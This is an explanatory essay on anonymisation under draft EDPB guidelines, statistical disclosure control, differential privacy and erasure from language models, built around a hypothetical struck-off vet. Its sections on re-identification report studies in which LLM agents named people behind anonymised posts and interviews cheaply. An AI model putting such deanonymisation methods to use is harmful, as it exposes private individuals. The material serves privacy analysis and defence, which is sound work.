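Under the draft, a name is only one of several ways to distinguish a person from others so that they can be treated differently. In one of the EDPB's examples, a camera shows a street where many people are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one is doing both. That combination identifies the person on that street, even if nobody watching knows who they are. In Kovel's case, being treated differently could mean that a farmer calls another vet.

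A controller can assess anonymity in two ways. Under the contextual approach, it works out who might obtain the data and what each person could do with them. Under the simplified approach, it ignores the differences between these people and asks whether identification is possible in theory. A company can treat data that pass the simplified test as anonymous, but because the test can be stricter than the law, Kovel could not prove a violation just by showing that data fail it. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that organisations start with the simplified approach if they cannot confidently map what recipients can do, as is the case for a company whose chatbot is open to the public.

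One of the EDPB's examples shows how much the contextual approach depends on who has access to the data. A research institute holds a table of patients' diagnoses by sex, year of birth and part of the postcode. A patient's close friends could probably use it to learn the diagnosis if they knew the patient was in it. But the institute guards the table closely, and even if it leaked, it would be extremely unlikely to reach anyone who knew the patients. The institute therefore leaves people who know the patients out of its assessment. The chatbot company cannot leave out Kovel's neighbours, because they use the chatbot.

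The EDPB's list of people whose ability to identify someone may matter also includes journalists, rogue employees, intelligence agencies and criminals. digidata's *Anonymisation After SRB* calls this "adversarial sprawl" and argues for clearer rules about when each type of intruder is relevant. A hospital trying to share research data could reasonably make the same complaint, but it makes little difference to Kovel, whose case does not depend on unlikely intruders.

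Even if hardly anyone cares about a country vet's past, as the company might object, the EDPB cautions against relying on that lack of motive. Motives are hard to establish and can change, and people may identify someone by accident. A farmer who asks the chatbot how vets lose their licences might recognise Kovel in the answer without having looked for her. The value of identifying someone counts to the extent that it offsets the cost and effort, and the risks for the person doing it count too. But recognising Kovel takes a neighbour no money or effort, so idle curiosity is enough of a motive.

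The company also could not solve the problem by having its terms of service forbid users to identify people, because the draft does not treat a contractual ban as a legal prohibition. Even a legal prohibition only creates a presumption that people will obey it, which evidence of weak enforcement or earlier breaches can rebut. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make it quicker and cheaper to find and combine public sources, so a search that takes disproportionate effort today may not in a few years.

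### Unique records and linkable records

The EDPB sets out three criteria for the technical assessment, and data that meet all three count as anonymous. No Record Isolation and No Linkage concern how someone might pick a person out, and No Inference concerns what someone can deduce about a person from the data.

Data meet the No Record Isolation criterion if they contain no combination of attribute values that is unique to one person. A record means everything in the data known to relate to the same person, even if it is spread over several rows. PPC Land describes the EDPB's example of a table listing the sex, date of birth, postcode and autoimmune disease of five patients. All five combinations are unique, so the table fails the criterion. The more attributes a record has, the more likely it is to be unique.

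Data meet the No Linkage criterion if no record can be linked, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same individual in a different dataset, according to William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* (2026), another law firm's summary. In the EDPB's example, as PPC Land reports it, a board game shop removes the names from its purchase records, but some customers list the games they own on a public website. If their lists match the shop's records, the data fail the criterion.

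Data can fail a criterion without being personal, because a unique record may still not lead to anyone. PPC Land gives the example of a cinema survey with 30 free-text questions, where nearly every set of answers is unique but nothing in them points to a particular respondent. Similarly, linking two tables by sex, year of birth and part of a postcode does not identify anyone if several people share that combination and the second table adds nothing that identifies any of them. The controller has to apply the criteria again to the combined data.

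Kovel's story fails both criteria, and further analysis does not change this. Her profession, her region and the hearing make the story unique. Her neighbours know these facts, and anyone else can find her name in the newspaper's archive.

### k-anonymity and its successors

The legal test gives no figure for an "insignificant" likelihood. *Between nuance and caution*, a commentary on *SRB*, warns against reducing the test to subjective judgement that ignores statistical disclosure control, the methods statisticians use to publish data without revealing facts about individuals. Digidata points out that the EDPB's draft does not tell controllers when to use any particular method.

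Statisticians classify the columns of a table by how they can identify a person. A direct identifier, such as a name or an ID number, identifies one person by itself. A quasi-identifier, such as a birth year or a postcode, may identify someone only in combination with others. The remaining columns often include something sensitive, such as a diagnosis.

They also distinguish two kinds of harm. Identity disclosure happens when someone works out which record belongs to a person, and attribute disclosure when someone learns a new fact about a person, even without knowing which record is theirs.

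k-anonymity, which Latanya Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati developed in the late 1990s, protects against identity disclosure. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it belongs to at least *k* records. The publisher usually achieves this by removing the direct identifiers and making the quasi-identifiers coarser, for instance by replacing exact birth years with ranges.

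Suppose a clinic in Kovel's region publishes this table, in which every combination appears three times:

| Sex | Year of birth | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 1975–1979 | 41xx | Depression |
| Female | 1975–1979 | 41xx | Depression |
| Female | 1975–1979 | 41xx | Depression |
| Male | 1960–1964 | 41xx | Asthma |
| Male | 1960–1964 | 41xx | Diabetes |
| Male | 1960–1964 | 41xx | Hip fracture |

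A client of Kovel's knows that Kovel was born in 1977, lives in the area and went to this clinic. The client cannot tell which of the first three records is Kovel's, but all three women have depression, so the table reveals Kovel's diagnosis even though it is 3-anonymous. The EDPB also recognises that an outsider can learn something about a person who matches several records if nearly all of those records share a value.

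In 2006 Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed *l*-diversity to deal with this. In its simplest form, every group of records with the same quasi-identifiers must contain at least *l* different sensitive values. The three men have three different diagnoses, so their group would satisfy *l* = 3, but the women's group does not satisfy *l* = 2. If the women's diagnoses were changed to depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder, their group would also satisfy *l* = 3. The client would still learn that Kovel has a mental illness, because this form of *l*-diversity doesn't account for how similar the values are.

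t-closeness, which Ninghui Li and colleagues introduced in 2007, compares each group with the whole table. The distribution of sensitive values in a group must lie within a distance *t* of the overall distribution. Half the patients in the clinic's table have depression, but all the women do. One simple measure of distance adds up the absolute differences between the shares of each diagnosis and halves the total, which gives 0.5 for the women. Li and colleagues used a measure that can also take account of how similar the values are. A smaller *t* reveals less about Kovel, but it also makes the table less useful to researchers. At *t* = 0, every group has the same mix of diagnoses as the whole table, and nobody can learn from it whether depression varies with age or sex.

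### How many other people fit Kovel's description

k-anonymity counts matching records in a table. To find out whether a description identifies Kovel, one has to count matching people in the population, since a person can be unique in a small table and still share every listed attribute with hundreds of people outside it.

Suppose her country has 5,000,000 people and the chatbot reveals that someone is a vet, a woman, from a particular region and born in a particular year. An outsider who has only national figures can estimate how many other people fit:

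| Fact added | Assumed share | Expected number of others who fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the country | all | 5,000,000 |
| Is a vet | 1 in 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Is a woman | 1 in 2 | 1,000 |
| Lives in the region | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Was born that year | 1 in 40 | 0.25 |

The last share is a rough figure for vets, whose working lives span about 40 years. Multiplying the four shares gives each other person a 1 in 20,000,000 chance of fitting the description. The chance that none of the 5,000,000 fits is therefore

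> (1 − 1/20,000,000)^5,000,000 ≈ e^−0.25 ≈ 0.78

So there is about a 78 per cent chance that Kovel is the only person who matches all four facts, even though none of them is unusual and they do not include the story of the hearing. Someone who found all the matching people and picked one at random would pick Kovel about 88 per cent of the time, because when anyone else matches, it is usually only one other person.

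The calculation assumes that the four facts are independent, for example that vets are as common in her region as elsewhere and that half of the vets of every age are women. Either assumption can be wrong. Based on national figures, the region would have about 20 vets, but it has only about a dozen. Using her 11 actual colleagues instead gives 11 × 1/2 × 1/40, or about 0.14 other people expected to match, and raises the chance that she is unique to 87 per cent. Correlation between the facts can also lower that chance. If four in five vets of her age are women, the original estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.4 other people, and the chance that she is unique falls to 67 per cent.

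The disciplinary history narrows the search much faster than her age does. Suppose the board has struck off 1 vet in 200 over the years. Among her 11 colleagues one would expect 0.055 others with that history, which makes Kovel unique with a probability of about 95 per cent before anyone mentions her sex or birth year. (In fact, she is the only one.)

The reinstatement shows how badly the independence assumption can fail. Suppose the board has reinstated 1 vet in 1,000. Multiplying 1/200 by 1/1,000 would suggest that only 1 vet in 200,000 has been both struck off and reinstated. But the board only reinstates vets it has struck off, so the correct figure is 1 in 1,000, 200 times higher. With 2,000 vets in the country, about two others would share Kovel's history. So if a company removed the region from its chatbot's story, only about three vets nationwide would still fit it, and the year of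 the hearing would probably tell them apart.

### A model has no rows

None of the table methods transfers easily to a language model. To make a table k-anonymous, the publisher counts the records that share each combination of values and makes the values less specific until every group is large enough. A model's weights have no such records or columns. The EDPB's broad idea of a record would cover everything in the model that relates to Kovel, but the company cannot list all of that and can only sample it by asking the model questions.

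k-anonymity also requires someone to decide in advance which attributes outsiders might know. The clinic can limit its table to three quasi-identifiers, but a chatbot user may put any fact about Kovel into a question, such as her husband's job, the colour of her van or the farm where she once treated a prize bull. The same fact can also play different parts. For a client who knows Kovel's name, the hearing is the sensitive thing to discover. For a stranger who starts with the hearing, it is a quasi-identifier that leads to her.

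Several answers can also identify a person together when none does so alone. One answer might fit all 12 vets in the region, another the six women among them, and a third the two people who ran a particular kind of practice that year. Only one person may fit all three. Statistical offices face the same problem when they publish several tables from one survey, but they can check each new table against the old ones before releasing it. A chatbot produces a new answer for every question, and the company that runs it does not know what a user has already learned elsewhere.

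The population count is easier to carry over because it needs only a description, not a table. The company could collect the model's answers about the struck-off vet, combine the details and estimate how many real people fit them. If the number is close to one, the answers still identify Kovel. A larger number is weaker evidence that she is safe, because a neighbour may ask a question the company did not think of, or know something about her that no tester does.

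## How often unnamed people are re-identified

The estimate that Kovel is the only person who fits her description used invented shares. Studies of real populations report rates from under 1 per cent to 99.98 per cent, partly because researchers have counted three different things:

- A person is **unique in the sample** if no other record in a particular dataset has the same combination of values.
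- A person is **unique in the population** if nobody else has that combination, inside the dataset or outside it.
- A person is **actually named** if someone puts a name to the record and the name is right.

Even a person whose combination of details is unique in the whole population stays unnamed until somebody finds a source that connects those details to a name, such as a newspaper archive or a neighbour's memory.

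### Birth date, sex and postcode

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 US census that 87 per cent of Americans had a unique combination of sex, full date of birth and five-digit ZIP code (the US postcode). The share fell to 53 per cent with town in place of ZIP code, and to 18 per cent with county.

The census tables gave ages but not birth dates, so Sweeney compared the number of people in each age group with the number of combinations available to them. For ages 19 to 24 there are 6 × 365 × 2 = 4,380 combinations of birth date and sex. If more people than that lived in a ZIP code, she treated none of them as unique, and otherwise she treated all of them as likely to be unique. That is too generous when a group is nearly as large as the number of combinations. If 4,000 people are spread at random over 4,380 combinations, the chance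 that a given person shares theirs with nobody is

> (1 − 1/4,380)^3,999 ≈ 0.40

So only about 1,600 of the 4,000 would be unique.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, recalculated the figure from the number of people of each sex and year of age in each area, assuming that births are spread evenly over the year. The result was 61 per cent for 1990 and 63 per cent for 2000. Sweeney gave too little detail about her method for Golle to explain why her figure was 87 per cent, but her counting rule probably accounts for much of the gap.

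Golle also showed how much depends on the precision of the birth date. These are the shares of the US population in 2000 who were unique by sex, place and date of birth:

| What is known of the birth date | With ZIP code | With county |
|---|---|---|
| Year only | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Year and month | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

To name someone, an outsider also needs a list with names on it. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20, which gave the name, address, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. According to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from her project, her earliest example was the former governor William Weld, whose medical information she found by matching these facts to a voter list.

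A larger test in 2013 used profiles that volunteers had published in the Personal Genome Project. Schneier (2013) reports in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* that 579 of the 1,130 volunteers reviewed by Sweeney's team had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team named 241 of them, or 42 per cent, using voter rolls and other public records. The project confirmed 97 per cent of the names, counting nicknames as correct, while AboutMyInfo gives a range of 84 to 97 per cent. The team therefore correctly named 35 to 40 per cent of the 579. This is well below either estimate of uniqueness, as expected, because someone whose details are unique still can't be named if they are missing from the available records.

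The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* argued that this result should not be taken as evidence against de-identification. Golle's table supports that view, because replacing the birth date with the birth year removes almost all the uniqueness. But this works only if a few known columns contain most of the identifying information. In Kovel's story, the profession and the hearing identify her, and her year of birth hardly matters.

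### Film ratings and phone locations

Some datasets hold hundreds of facts about each person, and almost any of those facts can help identify someone. In 2008 Narayanan and Shmatikov studied film ratings that Netflix had released without names for a competition. They linked some of the records to public profiles on the film site IMDb using only a few film preferences.

As Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, the method compares the films that two profiles have in common and gives more weight to rarely rated ones. Two profiles that share an obscure documentary are more likely to belong to the same person than two that share a blockbuster. The method accepts the best match only if the evidence is strong enough. Lermen and colleagues also point out that earlier studies of this kind had to check their real-world matches by hand or by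 guesswork.

De Montjoye and colleagues (2013) found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in a dataset of mobile phone location traces. This figure measures how many people were unique within the dataset. To name one of them, an outsider would have to know four such points about that person. The review *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* (2015) nevertheless describes the result as a way to de-identify users "with an accuracy of 95%".

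The rate also varies between places. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* (2015) found that four points singled out nearly 75 per cent of frequent callers in Shenzhen, China, and that more points raised the share only to about 80 per cent. People who rarely use their phones leave fewer points to match.

Uniqueness declines only slowly as datasets grow, even though more people could share a pattern. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021) used locations accurate to about a square kilometre and an hour, and found a lower bound of 22 per cent for the risk. The UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data treats 5 per cent as acceptable.

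A publisher can also release a small random sample and argue that an apparent match may be wrong because someone outside the sample could fit equally well. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, answered this with a statistical model that estimates how likely a particular person's match is to be correct, even when most of the population is missing from the data. The model accounts for dependence between attributes, so it avoids the mistake of multiplying the shares of struck-off and reinstated vets as if they were independent. They tested it on 210 populations.

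Their best-known result is that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98 per cent of Americans. This figure is an estimate from the model, and nobody had named these people, although TechCentral.ie, a technology news site, reported that they "were correctly re-identified". The method is still closer to what Kovel needs than an average is, because it gives a probability for one person.

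### Matching free text to a name

All these methods need structured data, such as dates, ratings or coordinates. Kovel's story is ordinary prose, and until recently a person had to read such text and follow up the clues by hand.

Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer people's location, occupation and income from their online posts with high accuracy. Du and colleagues later reported 85 to 92 per cent accuracy for a system of four cooperating models. These systems inferred quasi-identifiers, not names. Du and colleagues searched LinkedIn by hand to match the inferred attributes to a person.

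Lermen and colleagues automated that last step with an AI agent, a model that can carry out a series of web searches by itself and decide what to look for next. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so the right answers were known. They summarised each user's posts, removed direct identifiers and asked the agent who the person was. They also tried two groups of Reddit users and a set of anonymised interviews with scientists:

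| Group | People | Right name | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 |
| Reddit users on academic forums | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| Reddit users discussing careers | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 |

(The outcomes for Hacker News add up to 337. For the scientists there was no answer key, and the researchers judged the matches themselves.)

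The system correctly named 67 per cent of the people in the Hacker News group (its recall), and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, where a human investigator might have needed hours. The system did worse on the career group, probably because most of that group's posts were about general software topics.

In a larger experiment, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99 per cent precision they found 45.1 per cent of these people, although a separate analysis in the same paper gives 33.0 per cent for the same precision and pool size. An adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1 per cent. A larger pool made the task only moderately harder. At 90 per cent precision, the share found fell from 68 per cent with 1,000 candidate accounts to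 55 per cent with 89,000.

People who write more are easier to match. In a test with Reddit users who discussed films in different forums, the method correctly matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more, at 90 per cent precision.

### Who was in the tests, and who was not

The Hacker News users had all published their identity, so they may also have written more freely about their jobs and lives than people who wanted to stay anonymous. The edited summaries kept details such as universities and colleagues' names. Lermen and colleagues accept that these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still apply to other people, since a cautious system gives no name when it has too few clues.

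That reply doesn't fully deal with base rates. In the LinkedIn experiment, everyone the system looked for had an account in the pool. In practice, many of the people an investigator looks for will have none, and any match the system offers for them is wrong. The paper sets out how precision depends on this:

> precision = *pc* / (*pc* + *pw* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of people who have a match in the pool. The system matches a share *c* of them correctly and a share *w* wrongly. It also proposes a match for a share *f* of the people who have none.

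Using old and new posts by the same Reddit users, the researchers estimate that if only 1 person in 10,000 had a match, the system would still find about 9 per cent of matchable people at 90 per cent precision. That requires *f*, the share of people without a match who are wrongly given one, to be at most about one in a million. The test included only about 5,000 people without a match, far too few to measure a rate that low. If *f* were really 1 in 10,000, the test would more likely than not have produced no false matches, yet precision would be about 8 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that their measure varies a lot when matches are this rare.

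This is a serious objection to claims about searching the whole internet. It is much weaker in Kovel's case, because a user who has read the chatbot's story already knows that the vet exists and works in that region, and there are only a dozen candidates.

### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. Using a model with web search, Li matched six of the 24 to specific publications. Each interview took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have a single author, but a match to a jointly written paper only narrows the search to its authors.

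Li re-identified the scientists in 25 per cent of the interviews tried, but they make up only about 5 per cent of all the scientists. When Li notified Anthropic, the company answered that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. They accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, which left 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent of the interviews. Repeating the search removes random errors, but a model can also make the same mistake every time. Without the participants' real names, nobody can tell how many of the 43 matches are correct, or how many other participants a better search would have found.

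Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews about real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, so that they would know the right name for each interview. A model wrote each interview from facts on the person's public web pages, and the researchers then redacted any direct identifiers they found. They also blocked search results from the forum where they had found these people. The five best of the 15 configurations they tested each gave the right name for 47 to 48 per cent of the interviews.

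The scoring was lenient, because a response counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in a list of candidates. Six of the configurations got only 18 to 45 per cent of all their names right. But the models also rated their confidence in each name, and 89 to 97 per cent of the names they rated highly were right. A user who ignores the low-confidence names therefore gets fewer answers, but most of them are right.

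More than half of the 822 people were journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors or actors, and Wen and Li warn against applying their rates to the general population. Averaged over all configurations, the confident answers named 51 per cent of the professors but 6 per cent of the actors. Professors have distinctive publications, while many actors share the same film credits.

A country vet probably has a much smaller online presence than a professor, but a single page can be enough to identify them. Once a search result contained the person's name, the models identified that person 91 per cent of the time. The best configuration found such a page for only 53 per cent of the interviews. Whether Kovel can be identified therefore depends largely on whether a search can find the newspaper's report.

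However, Lermen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nyffenegger and colleagues in which models re-identified many people in Wikipedia text, but even the best models struggled with anonymised court decisions. Court decisions resemble a disciplinary ruling more closely than forum profiles do. But those models are now two years old, and press coverage of Kovel's hearing names her.

Wen and Li also used software to mask names and other named entities in 143 interviews where at least one configuration had already identified the person. Masking reduced average accuracy from 75 to 62 per cent, but at least one configuration still named the person in 85 per cent of the interviews. Ordinary phrases about a role, a project and a period of time were often enough to identify someone.

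Instructing the models to protect privacy lowered average accuracy further, to 22 per cent. But when a model withheld the name, it still described the person's distinguishing details in 58 per cent of cases. Kovel has the same problem with the chatbot's answers about the struck-off vet.

### What cheaper identification changes for erasure

Most of these experiments start with a text and use a model to work out who it is about. This is different from recovering a person from the model's weights. An agent that reads an anonymous account of the hearing could find Kovel's name on the newspaper's website even if its weights retained nothing about her.

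But the two can overlap. With web search switched off, three models in Wen and Li's tests still named the subjects of 15 to 28 per cent of the artificial interviews, using only their weights and the text they were given. One of the three, Kimi K3, often included the person's name in a search before any result had supplied it. When the researchers repeated those interviews without search, Kimi K3 again identified the person in 81 per cent of them.

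A model that has learned Kovel's story together with her name could identify her to a user who pastes in an anonymised version of the board's ruling. Erasing the story from the weights would prevent this, but the user could still identify her through the newspaper's website.

The studies also support the EDPB's expectation that AI agents will make identification cheaper, which matters because cost and time are factors in the legal test. Finding the extra information is usually the main expense, and the agents in these studies did it for a few dollars at most.

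A company also could not defend its data as anonymous just because the average success rate is low. Under the draft, a technique can be successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset, but the result must be reliable enough to act on. In the EDPB's example, someone who tries to infer the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation and gets one right has not succeeded if they cannot tell which one. The confidence ratings in *AgentDoxx* matter because they let a user pick out the names that are probably right.

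Kovel's neighbours can recognise her without an agent, but agents make it easier for strangers to identify her. An employer abroad who would never have searched a small region's newspaper can now have an agent do it for about the price of a coffee. Leaving the region out of the chatbot's story would not help much, because only about three vets in the country would still fit it, and an agent could look them up within minutes.

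## Inferences that depend on a person's data and inferences that do not

If a chatbot's training text showed that most country vets own a dog, the chatbot will probably predict that Kovel owns one, and erasing her data would not change that prediction. But if the model can describe the hearing only because the newspaper's report was in the corpus, that description depends on her data. A workable definition of erasure has to separate these two cases. Statisticians faced the same problem with published tables long before language models existed.

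### Dalenius's demand

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a definition of disclosure. As *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2024) presents it, a disclosure occurs if a data release lets someone determine a person's record more accurately than they could without the release. Under this definition, perfect privacy would mean that published data reveal nothing new about anyone.

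Under this definition, almost every useful statistic is a disclosure. If a statistics office publishes the share of country vets who own a dog, everyone can make a better guess about whether Kovel owns one. According to *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017), Dalenius himself called the elimination of disclosure "not operationally feasible" and thought it would unreasonably restrict what statisticians could release.

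In *Differential Privacy* (2006), the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork gave a proof, obtained with Moni Naor, that no useful database can guarantee that it reveals nothing about a person that could not be learned without it. Her example is the height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter. Suppose that Gross's exact height is a secret, but someone knows she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If a database reveals the average height of Lithuanian women, that person can work out Gross's height, even though the database contains no data about her.

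The proof constructs a hint of this kind for any release that people could not have predicted. Suppose an insider knows that Kovel's bank PIN is 4092 and that the statistics office is about to publish a count of 5,276 dairy cows in her region. The insider adds the two numbers digit by digit, dropping any tens, and passes on the result, 9268. The hint leaves every PIN possible for someone who cannot predict the count. Once the count is published, anyone with the hint can subtract it digit by digit and recover the PIN. Encryption avoids this problem by giving the intended reader a key that an eavesdropper lacks, but the intended reader of public statistics may also be the snoop.

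Nobody expects insiders to publish hints like that, so the proof does not mean that ordinary statistics are dangerous. But it rules out "reveals nothing new about anyone" as a standard for a chatbot as well as a table, because people use both to learn things they did not know.

### The smoker who never joined the study

Dwork instead asked what difference a person's own data make. Dwork and Roth illustrate this with a smoker in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014). A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, so an insurer raises the premiums of a man it knows to be a smoker. The insurer now knows more about him, so by Dalenius's definition there was a disclosure. But the study would have reached the same conclusion without him, so Dwork and Roth hold that it did not leak his information, whether or not he took part.

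*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) also explains that statisticians traditionally compared what someone could learn about a person before and after a release, which treats even "smoking causes cancer" as a privacy violation. Comparing a release that used the person's data with one that did not avoids this problem.

The distinction became the subject of a public dispute over the 2020 US census. Kenny and colleagues predicted voters' ethnicity from their surnames and addresses, using census data to which the Census Bureau had applied Dwork's method. They found the predictions about as accurate as those from the older data and concluded that the method might not protect everyone. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that the predictions rested on a relationship between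 names, places and ethnicity across the population, and that to treat such inference as a privacy violation "is to define science to be a privacy attack".

They also argued that such a prediction is not about the individual, because it changes when she moves house or changes her name. This is weaker support than it seems, because the chatbot's answer also changes if a user asks about a struck-off vet in another region, even though its original answer came from Kovel's data. To find out where an answer comes from, one has to change the data while keeping the question the same.

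Whether an inference depends on a person's data also varies with the size of the group. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* describes a method that guesses each respondent's race from the majority in their census block, and calls it a "simple inference non-attack" because the census is meant to support such guesses. In a block of 500 people, removing one respondent hardly ever changes the majority, so the guess rarely depends on any one person's answer. But in a block of three where two people gave the same answer, removing one of those two leaves a tie, so the guess depends on that person's own answer.

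### The No Inference criterion

In 2014 the EDPB's predecessor described the risk of inference as the possibility of deducing one attribute from others "with significant probability". In *Testing the robustness of anonymization techniques*, Acs, Castelluccia and Le Métayer (2016) objected that if this definition is read broadly, only a useless dataset could pass, since the purpose of a dataset is to let people infer things. Under the EDPB's narrower 2026 draft, data meet the No Inference criterion if nobody can draw a *specific and meaningful* inference from them.

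An inference is specific if it concerns a single identified or identifiable person. For it to be meaningful as well, three conditions must hold:

- using the inferred information is liable to affect the person's rights and interests;
- the inference relies on the data under assessment;
- nobody could have obtained it from general knowledge or from data about the population at large.

"The population at large" means a large group whose characteristics someone has extrapolated from a sample, without keeping any connection to the individuals in that sample.

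The EDPB gives the example of the statement "Green is a popular colour", from which someone might infer that Connor likes green. That inference is personal data about Connor, but the original statement remains anonymous. Likewise, a bank may learn from old loan records that people with certain attributes tend to default, and use this to predict whether a new customer who was never in the records will default. The prediction is personal data about the customer, but it does not make the old records personal data about them.

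In paragraph 82, the EDPB extends the criterion to AI models, which it treats as data that represent correlations in the original information. A user can prompt a model with additional information to infer something new about a particular person, and if that inference is also meaningful, the model fails the criterion. For example, the prompt "Which vet in that region was struck off?" supplies the profession, the region and the striking-off as additional information. As with the other two criteria, failing only leads to further analysis, but in Kovel's case that analysis is short because her neighbours can name her.

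The EDPB wrote the criterion to decide whether data are anonymous, and its draft does not define erasure. The condition about reliance still helps with an erasure request, because it separates statements that can be prevented by removing Kovel's data from those that cannot.

### Three ways to show what an inference relies on

The EDPB says that a controller should ideally trace how someone draws the inference. In one example, a company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that it has six engineers and that five of them, who form one team, earn €480,000 together. Subtraction gives the sixth engineer's salary, €70,000. Every step is visible, and the result clearly relies on that engineer's pay. The chatbot company can rarely trace an inference this way, because training spread the influence of the newspaper's report over billions of weights.

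Where tracing is impossible, the controller can compare two versions of the data in a leave-one-out test, which footnote 43 explains more formally. Let *D* be the original data, *D′* a copy without any data relating to the person, and *A* the process that produces the data under assessment. For a language model, *A* is training, *A*(*D*) is the company's model and *A*(*D′*) is the reference model. An inference about the person depends on their data if it works only with *A*(*D*), but not if it works the same way with both. It is difficult to decide which records to leave out of *D′* when other people's documents also describe Kovel, but for now we assume that the company has found and removed them all.

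Acs and colleagues had proposed a similar procedure, called "differential testing", ten years earlier. For each person in a dataset, a program predicts a sensitive attribute from the anonymised data. It then removes the person's record, anonymises the rest again and repeats the prediction. The researchers compare the full set of probabilities from each prediction, such as the probability of every possible diagnosis, without checking whether the prediction is correct. Comparing predictions without checking their accuracy suits erasure too, because a false claim can still depend on a person's data, as it would if the model garbled the newspaper report and claimed that Kovel lost her licence for fraud.

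If the controller has deleted the original data and can neither trace nor compare, it can rely on a rebuttable presumption by showing that the inference could have come from general knowledge or from information about the population at large. The company could easily show this for "Kovel owns a dog", but not for the year of her hearing. The presumption is rebuttable because it can be wrong. The model may have learned about the dog from an interview with Kovel, even though anyone could have guessed it.

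The comparison needs care in small groups, as one of the EDPB's examples shows. A company surveys a team about its line manager. The manager learns only that everyone answered and that nobody gave a score above 3, and can conclude that every member of the team is critical. Suppose the team has six members and the company removes one person's answer. The other five low scores still suggest, almost as well as before, that the sixth person is critical. But those scores describe five colleagues rather than a general population, and the EDPB holds that the survey result relates to each team member. Similar results with and without a person's data therefore show a general pattern only if the remaining data describe a large group.

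### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns the comparison into a mathematical guarantee. In Dwork's definition, a randomised computation *K* is ε-differentially private if, for all datasets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in at most one record, and for every set *S* of possible outputs,

> Pr[*K*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*K*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

The probabilities come from randomness in the computation. The data holder chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing one record can make any outcome at most about 10.5 per cent more likely.

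Suppose the veterinary board wants to publish how many vets in Kovel's region it has ever struck off. The true answer is 1 with her record and 0 without it. Dwork's method adds random noise, whose typical size is the largest change that one record can cause, divided by ε. Here that is 1 / 0.1 = 10. If the board publishes 4, readers learn almost nothing about Kovel or the region. In a count of all 2,000 vets in the country, an error of about 10 would hardly matter. The method hides individuals but preserves facts about large groups, which is why the smoker's insurer can still learn that smoking causes cancer.

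Like the leave-one-out test, differential privacy compares results with and without someone's data. But differential privacy is a property of the whole process and holds for every dataset, every question and any outside knowledge an attacker may have. The EDPB's comparison concerns one inference from one actual dataset, so if the model passes when testers ask about Kovel's dog, they still have to ask about her licence. Acs and colleagues accept that their test gives a weaker guarantee than differential privacy for much the same reason.

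Differential privacy goes further than the legal criterion in one respect, because it also limits differences that would never affect anyone's rights. The company has to build it into the training. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that it limits the influence of the training data but does not carry out a later request to remove particular information.

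### Fifty documents about one person

The guarantee applies to one record. In a text corpus a record may be a single document, and a newspaper's story can appear in many of them. For a group of *c* records, Dwork's limit becomes e^(ε*c*). If 50 documents tell Kovel's story and ε is 0.1 for each, then

> 50 × 0.1 = 5, and e^5 ≈ 148

An outcome with a probability of 0.5 per cent without these documents could have a probability of up to 74 per cent with them. For a single document the limit would be about 0.55 per cent. The real effect may be much smaller than these limits, but a company that promises ε = 0.1 per document guarantees Kovel very little protection.

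Dwork expects protection to weaken as groups grow, because the purpose is to publish facts about large groups. That is reasonable when the 50 records describe 50 smokers, but Kovel needs protection that holds when all 50 describe her. The company could treat everything about one person as a single record and limit its combined influence. It would first have to find every document about her, including the forum thread that never uses her name.

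### Machine unlearning

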